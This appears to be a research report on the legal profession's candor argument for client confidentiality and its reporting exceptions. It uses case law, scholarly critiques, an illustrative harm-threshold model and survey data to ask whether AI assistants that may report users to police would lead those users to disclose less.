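# The candor argument for confidentiality, and whether AI that can report its users makes them disclose less

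## What the candor argument says and where it comes from

In the United States, as in most legal systems, a lawyer must keep a client's information secret. This rule can sometimes keep a lawyer from making a phone call that would prevent harm. The profession usually defends it by arguing that clients who can speak freely tell their lawyers what they are planning, and that a lawyer who hears of a bad plan can talk the client out of it. This is the candor argument for confidentiality. Judges and bar associations have relied on versions of it since the nineteenth century. It is now relevant to AI assistants too, because some of the companies that run them pass certain users' conversations to the police.

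Suppose the owner of a small building firm plans to get his bank to renew a loan by showing it invoices for work he never did. He mentions the plan to his lawyer. She tells him that it is fraud, what sentence he might face, and how easily the bank can check an invoice, and she suggests asking for a longer repayment term instead. He drops the idea. She could dissuade him only because he told her. According to the candor argument, he would have discussed the loan without mentioning the invoices if he had thought she might call the bank.

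The example is invented and was written to end well. It is just as easy to imagine a builder who listens to the lawyer and sends the invoices anyway, in which case the bank loses its money because she stays silent. Which kind of builder is more common, and how many of each would withhold information from the lawyer under a different rule, are questions of fact.

### Two rules of secrecy

In ordinary talk, "confidentiality" covers two legal rules. One, the duty of confidentiality, is a rule of professional ethics. The American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' body, drafts Model Rules that each state adopts or amends. Under the ABA's *Rule 1.6*, a lawyer must not reveal what she learns while representing a client unless the client gives informed consent, the work implies permission, or a listed exception applies. The duty bars disclosure to anyone, including banks and the lawyer's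 own friends.

Privilege is a rule of evidence that matters only when a court or another official body tries to force someone to give information. Courts can ordinarily call any witness who knows something relevant, but a privilege exempts certain communications from that power. The California Law Revision Commission staff's *Attorney-Client Privilege After Client's Death (Discussion of Issues)* (2008) explains that the exemption exists to serve some other interest, not because the evidence is unreliable.

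The duty of confidentiality is broader than the privilege. According to the official comment in the Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2014), the duty covers all information relating to the representation, whatever the source, while privilege protects what client and lawyer tell each other in confidence for legal advice. If a supplier tells the builder's lawyer about the false invoices, that information falls under her duty but is not privileged. The law professor William Simon, in *Attorney-Client Confidentiality*, stresses that privilege covers only communications, not the underlying facts. The bank's lawyers could therefore still ask the builder under oath whether he did the work.

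Within those limits, the privilege is strong. Fischel (1998), in *Lawyers and Confidentiality*, cites a 1976 Arizona murder case in which the court invoked it to keep two lawyers from testifying. Their client, who had since died, had told them that he committed the murder for which another man was on trial.

### When a lawyer may report, and when she must

A reporting exception permits or requires an adviser to reveal what someone has disclosed, in order to prevent harm. Three of the seven exceptions in the ABA's confidentiality rule are of this kind. A lawyer may reveal what she reasonably believes necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. She may also do so to prevent a client's crime or fraud that is reasonably certain to cause substantial injury to another's finances or property, if the client has used or is using her services to further it. Under the same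 condition, she may reveal information to prevent, mitigate or rectify that injury after the client has committed the crime or fraud. The other four exceptions let lawyers reveal information to get advice about their own compliance, pursue or defend claims involving the client, obey other law or a court order, and check for conflicts of interest when they change firms.

Under the condition about services, the lawyer may warn the bank if she is preparing the builder's loan papers, because he is then using her services for the plan. If he accidentally reveals the plan while she is handling an unrelated lease, the harm-prevention exceptions in the ABA's text don't allow her to warn the bank, however certain the loss.

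The ABA has widened these exceptions over time. An earlier version required the death to be imminent, so a lawyer who knew of a toxic spill that would kill people only later would have had to stay silent. FindLaw's *Debate Over an ABA Legal Ethics Rule Underscores Lawyers' Competing Obligations* uses that case to explain why the ABA dropped the word "imminent". The two financial exceptions date from 2003, when the ABA's House of Delegates narrowly passed them after the collapse of Enron and other accounting scandals.

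All of these exceptions are permissive, meaning that the lawyer "may" reveal information but does not have to. The introductory notes in the American Bar Association's *Excerpts from the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct for Lawyers* explain that "may" marks professional discretion, and that a lawyer who chooses not to act should not be disciplined. Kansas gives its lawyers broader discretion, allowing them to reveal information to prevent a client from committing any crime. The rule published by the North Dakota Courts makes disclosure mandatory in the gravest cases, requiring a lawyer to reveal what is necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm.

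A client can work out in advance what will happen if he talks when the reporting rule is mandatory, but when it is permissive he has to guess what his lawyer's conscience will allow. Even so, reporting is seldom the first step a lawyer should take. The Kansas comment advises lawyers to try, where practicable, to dissuade the client before revealing anything.

Under the crime-fraud exception, courts refuse the privilege to communications in which a client seeks the lawyer's help with a current or future crime or fraud. The exception depends on the client's purpose, so it can apply even when the lawyer is innocent. A client who admits a past fraud in order to be defended keeps the privilege, as does, generally, one who asks whether a plan would be lawful and accepts the answer. A client who asks how to make false invoices look convincing loses it. The exception lets a court compel testimony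 or documents, usually long after the event, but does not itself permit the lawyer to alert the bank. Because of the exception, a scrupulous lawyer cannot promise a client who wants help with a crime or fraud that their conversations will never be disclosed in court.

### How the bar and the courts put the argument

The current official version of the candor argument is in the second explanatory comment to the ABA's Rule 1.6, which the law firm McGuireWoods reproduces. The ABA argues that confidentiality builds trust, which encourages clients to seek legal help and to speak "fully and frankly" even about embarrassing or legally damaging matters. The lawyer needs that information to represent the client well and, if necessary, "to advise the client to refrain from wrongful conduct." The ABA also claims, without offering a count, that lawyers know from experience that "almost all clients follow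 the advice given, and the law is upheld."

The ABA ties the argument to what clients believe about confidentiality. It writes in the preamble to its Model Rules that people are more likely to seek legal advice, and so to heed their legal obligations, "when they know their communications will be private."

Kansas has kept an older comment that puts the matter more bluntly. It begins by conceding that a lawyer may foresee that a client intends serious harm to another person. But so far as lawyers are "required or permitted" to disclose a client's purposes, it continues, the client will hold back the very facts that would let the lawyer counsel against the wrong, and the public is better protected by open communication than by inhibited communication. Two things in this passage deserve notice. It is an argument about the safety of third parties, with the client's own interests nowhere in it,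 and it treats a permissive exception as chilling in the same way as a mandatory one. (It also sits beneath a rule that lets Kansas lawyers report any crime a client intends, so whoever adopted the rule cannot have found the argument conclusive.)

The courts' version developed around privilege, and its best-known theorist is John Henry Wigmore, author of the standard American treatise on evidence. Wigmore's definition, as Fischel quotes it from the 1905 edition, protects communications made in confidence by a client seeking legal advice from a professional legal adviser, unless the client waives the protection. Wigmore was generally wary of privileges because each one deprives courts of evidence. According to the California Law Revision Commission, he would recognize a privilege only where it was necessary to promote a valuable confidential relationship and essential to maintaining it. This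 test is demanding, and it depends on the empirical assumption that without the privilege the typical person would withhold what the adviser needs to hear.

The modern authority for the argument is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). The company and its general counsel had invoked attorney-client privilege against an Internal Revenue Service summons for documents. The Court upheld their claim. It said the privilege exists so that clients and attorneys will be "full and frank" with each other, and that the public gains from this because it helps people obey the law and helps the courts do justice. It had reasoned similarly in *Fisher v. United States* (1976), saying that clients will be reluctant to confide in their lawyers if they know that damaging information could be obtained more readily from the lawyer than from themselves. In *Hunt v. Blackburn*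 (1888), it had based the privilege on the need for legal help "free from the consequences or the apprehension of disclosure."

That was not the privilege's first rationale. It originally rested, Fischel recounts, on the oath and honor of the attorney, whom the courts wished to spare the indignity of testifying, and it belonged to the attorney and not to the client. The candor rationale took over later, under conditions that suited it unusually well. In the old common law the parties to a lawsuit could not testify. A litigant with something to hide was therefore safe so long as he argued his own case, and hiring a lawyer created the one person through whom the secret could come out. A New York court in 1864 explained the privilege in just these terms: to get people to employ attorneys at all, the law had to extend to attorneys the immunity that the party already enjoyed. Parties to civil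 suits can now be made to testify, and Fischel infers that the privilege does much less than it once did to bring clients through the door. (He thinks its chief beneficiaries today are lawyers, an economic critique with a long ancestry; Jeremy Bentham wanted the privilege abolished because it sheltered the guilty.)

No court in this line of cases measured whether clients behave as the argument requires. The Supreme Court came closest in *Swidler & Berlin v. United States* (1998), where it held that the privilege survives the client's death. The decision rested on the belief that clients may fear disclosure after death as much as disclosure during life. The justices noted that the few empirical studies they knew of "do not reach firm conclusions" about whether a narrower privilege would discourage candor. Keeping the privilege whole may have been a sensible default under uncertainty, but it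 is not evidence of how clients behave. Some writers on privilege doubt that anyone could test the point directly, because a researcher's presence at the consultation would destroy the privilege.

Opponents of the 2003 exceptions had no better evidence. In *Amendment of Model Rule 1.6*, written for the American College of Trial Lawyers, Varner (2004) warned that corporate clients facing possible disclosure might avoid outside counsel, choose counsel less likely to give cautious advice, or tell their lawyers fewer troublesome facts. These predictions are specific enough to check, but the College offered no data for them. Susan Martyn, in *In Defense of Client-Lawyer Confidentiality . . . and Its Exceptions*, supports confidentiality and most of its exceptions, but grants that neither the "true believers" in confidentiality's good consequences nor the "naysayers" have good empirical data.

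### The four links

Simon divides the argument into a disclosure premise (clients will not tell lawyers everything without assurances of confidentiality) and a benefit premise (informed legal advice serves law and justice). He also distinguishes disclosure of past facts from disclosure of future plans, which the official statements tend to conflate. Lawyers need past facts to enforce their clients' rights, and *Fisher* is chiefly about these. When clients disclose future plans, the supposed benefit is that the lawyer deters a wrong. The builder's invoices fall into this second category, as do most of the cases that make people want a reporting exception.

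For future plans, the argument holds only if four things are true. "Adviser" here means whoever receives the disclosure, whether a lawyer, therapist, doctor or AI assistant.

1. People know the rule, at least roughly.
2. A reporting exception makes them disclose less.
3. The adviser steers those who do disclose, which is to say succeeds in turning them away from the harmful plan.
4. The harm that steering prevents exceeds the harm that reports would prevent.

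The knowledge in the first link need not be accurate, because a legal rule can affect candor only through what people believe about it. The California Law Revision Commission allows that a general understanding that lawyers keep secrets may be enough to make a client open up, however well he understands the details. If clients have never heard of a reporting exception, a state can add one without making them less candid, at least until they learn of it. Clients who wrongly believe that their adviser reports everything will hold back even under the strictest secrecy rules.

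The second link is the chilling effect, in which people disclose less, or are less likely to seek advice at all, because they believe that what they say may be reported. A client who stays away gets no advice, while one who comes but leaves out the invoices still gets advice, though not on the issue that matters.

On the third link, Simon observes that a client who means to obey the law in any event does not need secrecy to describe his plans. A promise of secrecy matters only to someone who thinks he might go ahead even after learning that the plan is illegal. The chain therefore depends on how often people who are at best ambivalent about obeying the law take their advisers' advice. Lawyers' experience that nearly all clients take advice, even if correct, comes mostly from clients who already meant to obey.

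Only some of the clients whom lawyers dissuade count in favor of secrecy, though people often state the fourth link as if all of them did. Under a reporting exception, some clients still talk, and their lawyers can still try to dissuade them. The exception prevents lawyers from dissuading clients who fall silent because of it, but reports may avert harm when clients still speak and will not be dissuaded. Confidentiality is better on this ground if lawyers would have prevented more harm by dissuading the silent clients than reports would avert. Simon's remark that there is "virtually no information on the aggregate effects" applies to both amounts.

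The candor argument depends on every link, so one weak link is enough to undermine it. Suppose a reporting exception frightened many clients into silence, but lawyers had little influence over those clients' plans. The lost disclosures would then have prevented little harm, so the exception would have little downside.

### Defenses that do not rest on consequences

Some defenses of confidentiality rest on loyalty and don't need the candor argument. A lawyer is the client's agent, and agents owe their principals a fiduciary duty, which is a duty to put the principal's interests ahead of their own. Martyn traces the ethical rule of confidentiality partly to this duty. The client has given the lawyer information that could be used against him, and using it that way would be a betrayal even if no future client heard of it or changed his behavior.

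A related argument appeals to dignity. Martyn describes a deontological view, which judges acts by duties rather than results. On this view, secrecy respects the client's autonomy by guaranteeing trust and privacy in a relationship where he is vulnerable. Another argument, based on liberty, holds that people can use their freedom only if they can find out its legal limits, and that a lawyer who may inform on them makes it risky to ask.

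Simon disputes the appeals to trust and liberty. He argues that the appeal to trust is hard to reconcile with a rule that lets lawyers reveal confidences to collect a fee or defend themselves, and he asks why the client's trust in the lawyer should outrank a third party's trust in the client. On liberty, he replies that lawyers' fees already make legal knowledge harder to get, probably more so for most people than the risk of disclosure does, and that the client's victim has liberty too. These replies weaken the claim that lawyers should keep secrets even when others face serious harm, but not the more modest claim, which Simon accepts, that a lawyer needs a good reason to reveal anything.

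Protection against self-incrimination is the strongest of these defenses, though it is narrower. An accused person may refuse to testify against himself. If the state could make his lawyer testify, he would have to choose between keeping that right and telling his lawyer the facts. Simon leaves criminal defense out of his critique because he thinks the case for strong confidentiality is stronger there. But the argument mostly protects admissions about the past, so it gives the builder very little claim to confidentiality about invoices he has not yet sent.

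If the candor argument failed, the lawyer would still have reasons to keep her client's past wrongdoing confidential, along with many secrets that endanger nobody. But she could no longer claim that her silence about his plans makes the bank safer.

That claim matters more for AI assistants than for lawyers, because the other defenses of confidentiality fit assistants less well. Rule 1.6 does not bind the companies that run them, and users have not hired the software as a loyal agent, although their interest in privacy and dignity is as real as any client's. People confide in assistants about money, illness and quarrels, and occasionally about an intention to hurt themselves or someone else. Some of the companies now refer certain users to the police. Users who know this may say less, and an assistant can't try to talk them out of a plan they never mention.

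## When a reporting exception prevents more harm than it causes

Simple arithmetic makes the fourth link of the candor argument, the balance between steering and reports, more precise. The model below is a simplification made for this report, with invented numbers, and does not come from the scholars whose arguments follow it.

### The threshold

Imagine a group of people who are each contemplating one harm, all of the same gravity. Four numbers describe what happens to them:

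- d0 is the share who disclose the plan to an adviser under full confidentiality.
- d1 is the share who disclose it under a reporting exception.
- s is the share of disclosers whom the adviser steers away from the plan.
- r is the share of the remaining disclosers whom a report stops.

Anyone who stays silent carries out the plan. Under full confidentiality the adviser can prevent harm only by steering, so the share of harms prevented is d0 × s. Under the exception she tries steering first and then reports the people who will not listen, which prevents d1 × (s + (1 − s) × r). The exception therefore prevents more harm than confidentiality when

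d1/d0 > s / (s + (1 − s) × r)

The left side is the fraction of disclosure that survives the exception, and the right side is the threshold it has to clear.

In two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people each, 400 would disclose under confidentiality and 300 under the reporting exception, so the exception reduces disclosure by a quarter. In the stubborn group, advisers dissuade 30% of disclosers from causing harm, and reports under the exception stop half of the rest. Confidentiality prevents 120 harms in this group, while the exception prevents 195 (90 through advice and 105 through reports). In the receptive group, advisers dissuade 60% of disclosers, and reports stop only a fifth of the rest. Confidentiality prevents 240 harms in this group, while the exception prevents 204 (180 through advice and 24 through reports).

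Although disclosure falls by the same amount in both groups, the reporting exception prevents more harm than it causes only in the stubborn group. This is because advisers would have steered only 30 of the 100 people who go silent there away from harm, compared with 60 in the receptive group. Reports prevent more than three times as many harms as advisers would have in the stubborn group, but fewer than half as many in the receptive one. Disclosure could fall by about 54% in the stubborn group before confidentiality prevented as much harm as the exception, but by only 12% in the receptive group.

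The table gives the largest fall in disclosure that an exception can absorb, for other values of s and r.

| | Reports stop 20% of the rest | Reports stop 50% | Reports stop 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers steer 20% | 44% | 67% | 76% |
| Advisers steer 50% | 17% | 33% | 44% |
| Advisers steer 80% | 5% | 11% | 17% |

The ABA says that almost all clients follow their lawyers' advice. If that is true even of clients who are considering a harmful act, then lawyers belong in the bottom row or below it, and even a slight chilling effect would make a reporting exception cause more harm than it prevents. But it is doubtful that the claim holds for those clients, because lawyers' experience comes mostly from law-abiding ones.

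r is the chance that the adviser sends a report multiplied by the chance that the report works. If half of all lawyers would use a permissive exception, and half of their reports would succeed, r is only 0.25. A permissive rule can therefore be a poor choice if it frightens clients as much as a mandatory one (as the Kansas comment assumes) but produces half as many reports.

The ratio of d1 to d0 affects which rule prevents more harm, but the absolute level of disclosure does not. A researcher comparing the rules would therefore need to know only what fraction of the would-be wrongdoers who confide in advisers would stop, not how many confide, which is very hard to find out. The absolute level does determine how many harms are at stake, so if hardly anyone reveals a harmful plan to a lawyer under either rule, the choice between the rules matters little to potential victims.

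### Relaxing the assumptions

In the model, advisers steer clients equally well under both rules. In practice they may not, because a client who sees his lawyer as a possible informer may discount her advice. Even if the exception ended steering altogether, it would still stop more people in the stubborn group, where reports alone would stop 150 and advisers steer 120 under confidentiality. In the receptive group, where the exception already stops fewer people than confidentiality, weaker steering would widen the gap. But the exception could also improve steering. Simon calls the threat of disclosure the most potent inducement to comply, and strict confidentiality denies lawyers that threat. If the threat raised steering in the receptive group from 60% to anything above 75%, the exception would stop more people there too.

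Advisers also make mistakes. Some people who talk about doing harm would never do it, and they may lose a job or a marriage if the police visit them. In the stubborn group, the exception results in 75 fewer harms. If a mistaken report does a tenth as much damage as the harm the adviser feared, it would take 750 mistaken reports to cancel that benefit, which is more than three for each of the 210 people whom advisers rightly report. If a mistaken report does half as much damage, 150 are enough. The likely number of mistaken reports depends on how many harmless people talk the way dangerous ones do. An adviser who listens to a very large public, almost none of whom are planning harm, can be right about nearly everyone and still send more mistaken reports than correct ones.

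The people who fall silent may also differ from those who keep talking. The 400 disclosers in the receptive group include 240 whom an adviser can steer and 160 whom she cannot. If the 100 silent people all come from the 160, she still steers 240 and reports stop 12 of the other 60, so the exception prevents 252 harms, compared with 240 under confidentiality. If they all come from the 240, the exception prevents only 172. Simon observes that a promise of secrecy matters only to someone who might go ahead anyway, which suggests that the silent are harder to steer than average. This isn't proof, because someone who might go ahead anyway could be a waverer whom one good conversation would dissuade. The silent may also have graver plans. In the stubborn group, their plans would have to be three and a half times as grave as everyone else's before confidentiality prevented as much harm as the exception.

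An exception can also prevent some harms without any report. A plan that needs a professional's help, or even her reassurance, becomes riskier when she may report it, so some people will drop it. In the receptive group, confidentiality prevents 36 more harms than the exception does, so the two would be equal if the exception also deterred 36 of the 1,000 people from harm they would otherwise have done. Critics of confidentiality have relied on this possibility for two centuries.

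### Whether secrecy helps the wrong people

Bentham argued in *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827) that no harm would follow if lawyers had to testify and clients therefore stopped confiding in them. He reasoned that an innocent client has told his lawyer nothing that could hurt him, while a guilty client, whom the lawyer will warn at the outset, loses only some help in "concerting a false defence." When defenders of the privilege complained that a guilty client could no longer instruct his lawyer with safety, Bentham replied, "Not with safety? So much the better" (quoted in Fischel). He thought the whole object of penal law was to stop anyone considering a crime from counting on being safe afterwards.

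Bentham had in mind a client who confesses a past crime, and his two categories leave out the person who has only a plan. The builder with his unsent invoices has not defrauded anyone, but he does have something to hide. If he keeps quiet, he and the bank both lose a conversation in which his lawyer might have stopped him. Bentham asked "wherein will consist the mischief?" if clients do not confide in their lawyers, and in the receptive group it consists of 60 harms.

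Wigmore gave a different reply: in civil cases there is often no clear line between guilt and innocence, so the privilege does not simply shelter the guilty. Fischel answers that even if both sides have something to hide, that is no reason to let them hide it. He goes further than Bentham and argues that the privilege injures the innocent, because a client with nothing to hide cannot prove it by letting his lawyer speak freely. Other clients' lawyers make the same confident claims under the same secrecy, and a judge or jury has trouble telling the innocent clients from the guilty ones.

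Economists shifted the argument from guilt to incentives. *Legal Advice* (Shavell, 1998) defines legal advice as covering the likelihood and size of penalties as well as the content of the rules. A lawyer who honestly describes the builder's position may therefore tell him how unlikely he is to be caught. *Legal Advice about Contemplated Acts* (Shavell, 1988), which Fischel quotes, concludes that confidentiality is valuable to a client only because he may decide, based on the advice, to do something that turns out to be punishable.

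This seems right about what the client gains from the promise, but it doesn't follow that he will go ahead with his plan. Someone may consult a lawyer only if he can keep his options open, and then give up the plan after hearing the advice. Shavell and Simon both identify who needs the promise of secrecy, but they leave open what share of those people an adviser can dissuade.

Kaplow and Shavell (1989), in *Legal Advice about Information to Present in Litigation*, even give the candor argument some support. They distinguish advice about contemplated acts from advice given during a lawsuit, and find that only the former generally tends to steer people toward socially desirable behavior. Litigation advice helps clients choose which information a court will see, which tends to improve their outcomes, and people who expect such help may take it into account when deciding how to act. Their doubts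 about privilege therefore concern litigation. On their analysis the builder's conversation is the valuable kind, but there may not be many like it, because people often get legal advice only after they have acted, as Kaplow and Shavell (1990) note in *Legal Advice About Acts Already Committed*.

Legal advice given before a client acts is not always worth encouraging. Kaplow and Shavell (1992), in *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice*, used the standard economic model of accidents to examine whether people buy too much of it. When the advice is about correctly determined liability, they found that demand is socially optimal under strict liability, where an injurer pays for the harm he causes however careful he was, but excessive under a negligence rule, where he pays only if he was careless. When the advice identifies mistakes that the legal system is likely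 to make, they found that demand is excessive under both rules. Intuitively, a client who learns where courts go wrong can profit from their errors without making anyone safer. Simon describes confidentiality as a subsidy to clients, and a subsidy needs some further justification where people already buy too much advice.

Fischel goes furthest, arguing that confidentiality rules either have no effect on compliance with the law or reduce it, and "never increase" it. He reasons that clients who want to comply would ask for advice anyway. Others, who might have avoided a doubtful act out of caution, learn from their lawyers that the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty, or learn how to make an audit less likely. In *Upjohn*, the company's accountants had already discovered illegal payments to foreign governments, which the company would have had to disclose anyway. Fischel thinks its lawyers'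 confidential interviews served to reduce the penalty. He concedes to the Supreme Court that companies will investigate less thoroughly without the privilege, but argues that a company expecting lighter penalties has less reason to obey the law.

That is a serious objection to secrecy about past violations. "Never" is too strong for future ones, because a client may not have made up his mind. One builder who drops his invoices on his lawyer's advice refutes "never," though it would take a great many to show that confidentiality prevents more harm than it causes. Fischel concedes in a footnote that if confidentiality is weaker, clients may tell their lawyers less and leave them with nothing to disclose. He answers that the law already takes this risk with close friends and business associates, whom a court can compel to testify, and he asks why lawyers should be different. A defender of the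 candor argument would have to say that lawyers are better than friends at steering people away from violations.

Fischel's other main claim is that the rules exist to benefit lawyers, because secrecy makes their advice more valuable than an accountant's on the same tax question and so increases demand for it. Some of his best evidence is the history of the reporting exceptions. Under a canon that the ABA adopted in 1928, a client's announced intention to commit a crime was not a confidence that the lawyer had to respect. Another canon of the same year required lawyers to inform the victim of a fraud if the client would not put it right, and the ABA's 1969 code kept that duty. In 1972 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, relied on the duty in a lawsuit, arguing that lawyers who know of a client's securities fraud must stop it or disclose it. Two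 years later the ABA amended the rule to exclude privileged communications, and in 1975 it interpreted that exclusion so broadly that almost nothing remained of the duty. Lawyers' exposure to liability had changed in the meantime, but nothing had happened to show that clients were withholding information.

This is a good reason to distrust the bar's assurances about its own rules, but not to reject the rules, which might still prevent harm to others even if lawyers adopted them to protect themselves. Fischel also thinks the case for secrecy is stronger for doctors, therapists and clergy than for lawyers, because advice that improves someone's health does good in itself. The formula ignores this benefit. A patient who stops confiding in a therapist may lose treatment he needs, whether or not he would ever have hurt anyone.

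### Whether clients would talk anyway

If people have reason enough to be truthful without a promise of secrecy, d1 stays close to d0 and a reporting exception does almost no harm. In *The Costs of Confidentiality and the Purpose of Privilege* (2000), Leslie observes that clients want the best legal advice, so most are strongly motivated to tell their lawyers the truth. She expects companies to be especially forthcoming because they have the most to lose from a legal blunder. Some of these conversations would happen without privilege, and whenever a client claims it for something he would have said anyway, the court loses reliable evidence and nothing is gained. Leslie would still keep the privilege, because she accepts that some clients hesitate to reveal compromising facts and need the encouragement. She defends the limits that courts place on it so that it covers only those clients' statements.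 She also admits that no empirical evidence supports the usual assumptions about what clients tell whom.

Her argument works best for facts that are relevant to the problem the client wants solved. A company that needs to know whether a merger is lawful cannot get a useful answer if it hides the merger. But a harmful plan is often irrelevant to the advice the client wants. The builder wants a longer loan, and his lawyer can negotiate one without hearing about the invoices. He loses little by leaving them out, so even a small risk of a report might keep him from mentioning them.

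Allen, Grady and colleagues (1990), in *A Positive Theory of the Attorney-Client Privilege and the Work Product Doctrine*, identify a related mistake in older attacks on the privilege. Critics looked at the average client, who will talk to a lawyer anyway, but the rule matters to the marginal client, who is close to leaving something out. They defend the privilege using what they call contingent claims, legal claims that depend on facts the client thinks are bad for him. Suppose a driver has hit a pedestrian after entering an intersection against the light. He does not know that the pedestrian's own carelessness may be a defense, called contributory negligence, so he plans to deny that he ran the light. If he can safely tell his lawyer the truth, she can tell him about the defense, and he can admit running the light and still contest the claim. The privilege thus reduces perjury and preserves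 pedestrians' incentive to look before they step out.

Unlike most defenders of the privilege, Allen and colleagues accept that it obstructs the other side. They argue that it must make unfavorable facts harder for an opponent to obtain, or it would give clients no new reason to confide. They think Bentham, Kaplow and Shavell were wrong to treat a lawsuit as just a charge and a denial. If secrecy were bad simply because it helps liable clients, then by the same reasoning no liable client should have a lawyer.

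Fischel replies that the lawyer can begin by telling the driver that he will win if he was careful or if the pedestrian was careless. The driver then knows which facts will help him and has no need of secrecy. *Sanctifying Secrecy* (Thornburg, 1993) argues for abolishing the privilege for corporations in civil litigation, and dismisses the contingent-claim theory as a would-be replacement for older myths. Thornburg also notes that the usual premise that lawyers need all the facts undermines the privilege, since the opposing lawyer needs them too. Fischel's solution seems workable for a familiar defense such as contributory negligence, but it would be harder to use in a complicated case, where the lawyer may not know which defenses to explain until she has heard the client's story.

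Whoever is right, the theory does not apply to the builder, because Allen and colleagues expressly exclude lawyers' ethical duties and advice unrelated to litigation. The driver's admission concerns something he has already done, so a reporting exception limited to future harm would leave it confidential. But the driver may not understand that limit. If he has heard only that lawyers now report people, he may keep quiet about the light and lose an honest defense. That loss would be a harm caused by the reporting exception, but the formula doesn't count it because the driver was never contemplating harming anyone.

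### Simon's moderate confidentiality

Simon wants to replace the present rule with what he calls moderate confidentiality, under which a lawyer would still keep her client's secrets "except where disclosure is clearly necessary to avert substantial injustice." She would weigh the harm in each case instead of looking for a matching exception on a list, as the current rules require. If the loss were clear and serious enough, the builder's lawyer could warn the bank even if the builder had hired her only for an unrelated lease. The ABA's rule does not allow this.

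Simon's argument rests on a low estimate of s. He considers what a lawyer can say to a client who is tempted to break the law. She can describe the penalties, but that helps only if they are worse than the client feared, and in fields such as tax and labor law they are often milder. She can appeal to his long-term interests, but not honestly if he is likely to get away with it. Otherwise she can only make a moral appeal, which lawyers have no special training for, to someone whose respect for the law is shaky. Simon adds that the bar's rules reflect the same pessimism. If lawyers were good at talking clients out of crimes, confidentiality ought to be strictest for plans to kill, where success would prevent the most harm. Instead, the exception for death and serious injury is the one that every American jurisdiction has.

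This last argument is clever but not decisive. In the simple model, the gravity of the harm doesn't affect the threshold, because a harm ten times as grave makes steering a client away from it and successfully reporting it each ten times as valuable. Gravity does matter once the model includes false reports. A mistaken call to the police does about the same damage to the person reported whether the adviser feared a fraud or a killing, so the risk of a mistake is easier to justify when the feared harm is greater. The bar could therefore believe that lawyers are good at persuading clients and still make its exceptions widest for the gravest plans.

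An obvious objection to the moderate rule is that clients could not predict what their lawyers would consider a substantial injustice, and would say less to be safe. Simon replies that everyone has some idea of what a substantial injustice is. He adds that nobody has ever offered clients complete secrecy, so the fair comparison is with the present rule and its half-dozen exceptions, which few laypeople could absorb at a first meeting. He also argues that if a client's moral outlook differs so much from his lawyer's that he cannot guess what would appall her, she is unlikely to persuade him of anything, and strict confidentiality would protect a conversation with little chance of success.

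Simon responds to the worry that lawyers would judge such cases badly or inconsistently by noting that prosecutors already make such decisions every day under a duty to seek justice, and that lawyers sell their services on the basis of their judgment. A lawyer at least knows the facts of her own case, while whoever drafts a categorical rule has to know its effects across all cases, which Simon says nobody does.

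His proposal still has a problem that better drafting can't fix. The threat of disclosure can improve steering only if clients believe their lawyers would carry it out, but that belief also leads other clients to say nothing. A rule that raised s in this way would therefore tend to lower d1. In the receptive group, if belief in the threat raised steering from 60% to 80% and disclosure still fell by only a quarter, the exception would prevent 252 harms, compared with 240 without it. If the same belief cut disclosure by a third, the exception would prevent only 224.

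## Whether clients tell lawyers less when lawyers may report them

Sitting in on meetings between lawyers and clients would be the simplest way to learn whether a reporting exception makes clients hold back. *Obstacles to the Study of Lawyer-Client Interaction* (Danet, Hoffman and Kermish, 1980) describes a failed attempt to do this. Thornburg explains that lawyers refused to take part because their clients could have lost the privilege if an outsider was present. Other researchers have had to rely on questionnaires and interviews. They have asked clients what they told their lawyers and what they would tell them under a different rule, and they have asked lawyers to guess how candid clients are or would be.

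### Zacharias's survey of lawyers and clients

The best-known of these studies is Fred Zacharias's *Rethinking Confidentiality* (1989). Zacharias, then a law professor at Cornell, surveyed lawyers and clients in Tompkins County, New York, Cornell's home county. According to *Fred Zacharias's Skeptical Moralism*, a later appraisal of his work, he wanted to know how lawyers explained confidentiality and its exceptions to clients, and whether the exceptions led clients to hold anything back.

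Most of the lawyers told clients little about confidentiality. In Zacharias's figures, 22.6% "almost never" informed clients about it, and 59.7% did so in fewer than half of their cases. (The 59.7% probably includes the 22.6%, although some later accounts treat them as separate groups.) According to Klingele's *Confidentiality and Disclosure*, fewer than 28% of the lawyers who raised the subject explained that the duty was not absolute. Of the clients surveyed, 72.9% said that their first lawyer had not told them about confidentiality, and 42.4% believed that it had no exceptions.

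The answers Zacharias got about withholding depended heavily on how he worded the question. Under the rules as they stood, 11.3% of clients admitted they had kept information from their lawyers. When he asked what they would do if lawyers had no firm obligation of confidentiality, half of all subjects predicted they would withhold something. But only 15.1% predicted this when he described a lawyer who promised confidentiality and named in advance the "specific types of information" that the promise did not cover.

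The gap between 50% and 15.1% is the most useful result in this literature. A reporting exception leaves most of the duty of confidentiality in place, so it is much closer to the case of the lawyer who lists her exceptions than to that of the lawyer who promises nothing. The gap also counts against Wigmore's view, recounted in Leong's *Attorney-Client Privilege in the Public Sector*, that a privilege must be absolute because people who are sure of secrecy only in some circumstances will still hold back. Most of the people Zacharias asked did not expect to hold back in that situation.

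These percentages give a rough estimate of d1/d0, the surviving disclosure in the model above. Suppose that 11.3% of clients withhold something now. If the 15.1% who would withhold something under listed exceptions include all of them, the share who disclose everything drops from 88.7% to 84.9%, a fall of about 4%. If the 15.1% all come from clients who now tell their lawyers everything, the fall is about 17%. Disclosure in the stubborn group could fall by 54% before the exception did more harm than good, so the exception is worthwhile there in both cases. In the receptive group, where the limit is 12%, it is worthwhile if disclosure falls by 4% but not if it falls by 17%.

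The estimate assumes that clients who are planning harm react to an exception as other clients do, which may well be false. Most people consult lawyers about house sales, divorces and wills, and an exception for planned crimes gives them nothing to fear. Suppose that five clients in every hundred have a harmful plan, and that the exception leads all five to withhold information, along with ten others who misunderstand it. A survey would show only 15% of clients withholding information, even though the exception had prevented every disclosure of a harmful plan, the kind of disclosure that the candor argument is about.

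Zacharias also gave his subjects hypothetical cases in which the rules clearly forbade the lawyer to disclose information, but the moral reasons for disclosing it were strong. In typical cases, the lawyer knew where a kidnapping victim was, or knew that someone had been falsely accused. In nearly all the cases, a substantial majority thought the lawyer should disclose. He then asked whether people would be less willing to consult a lawyer who could disclose in such a case, and fewer than 25% said yes in each of twelve hypotheticals.

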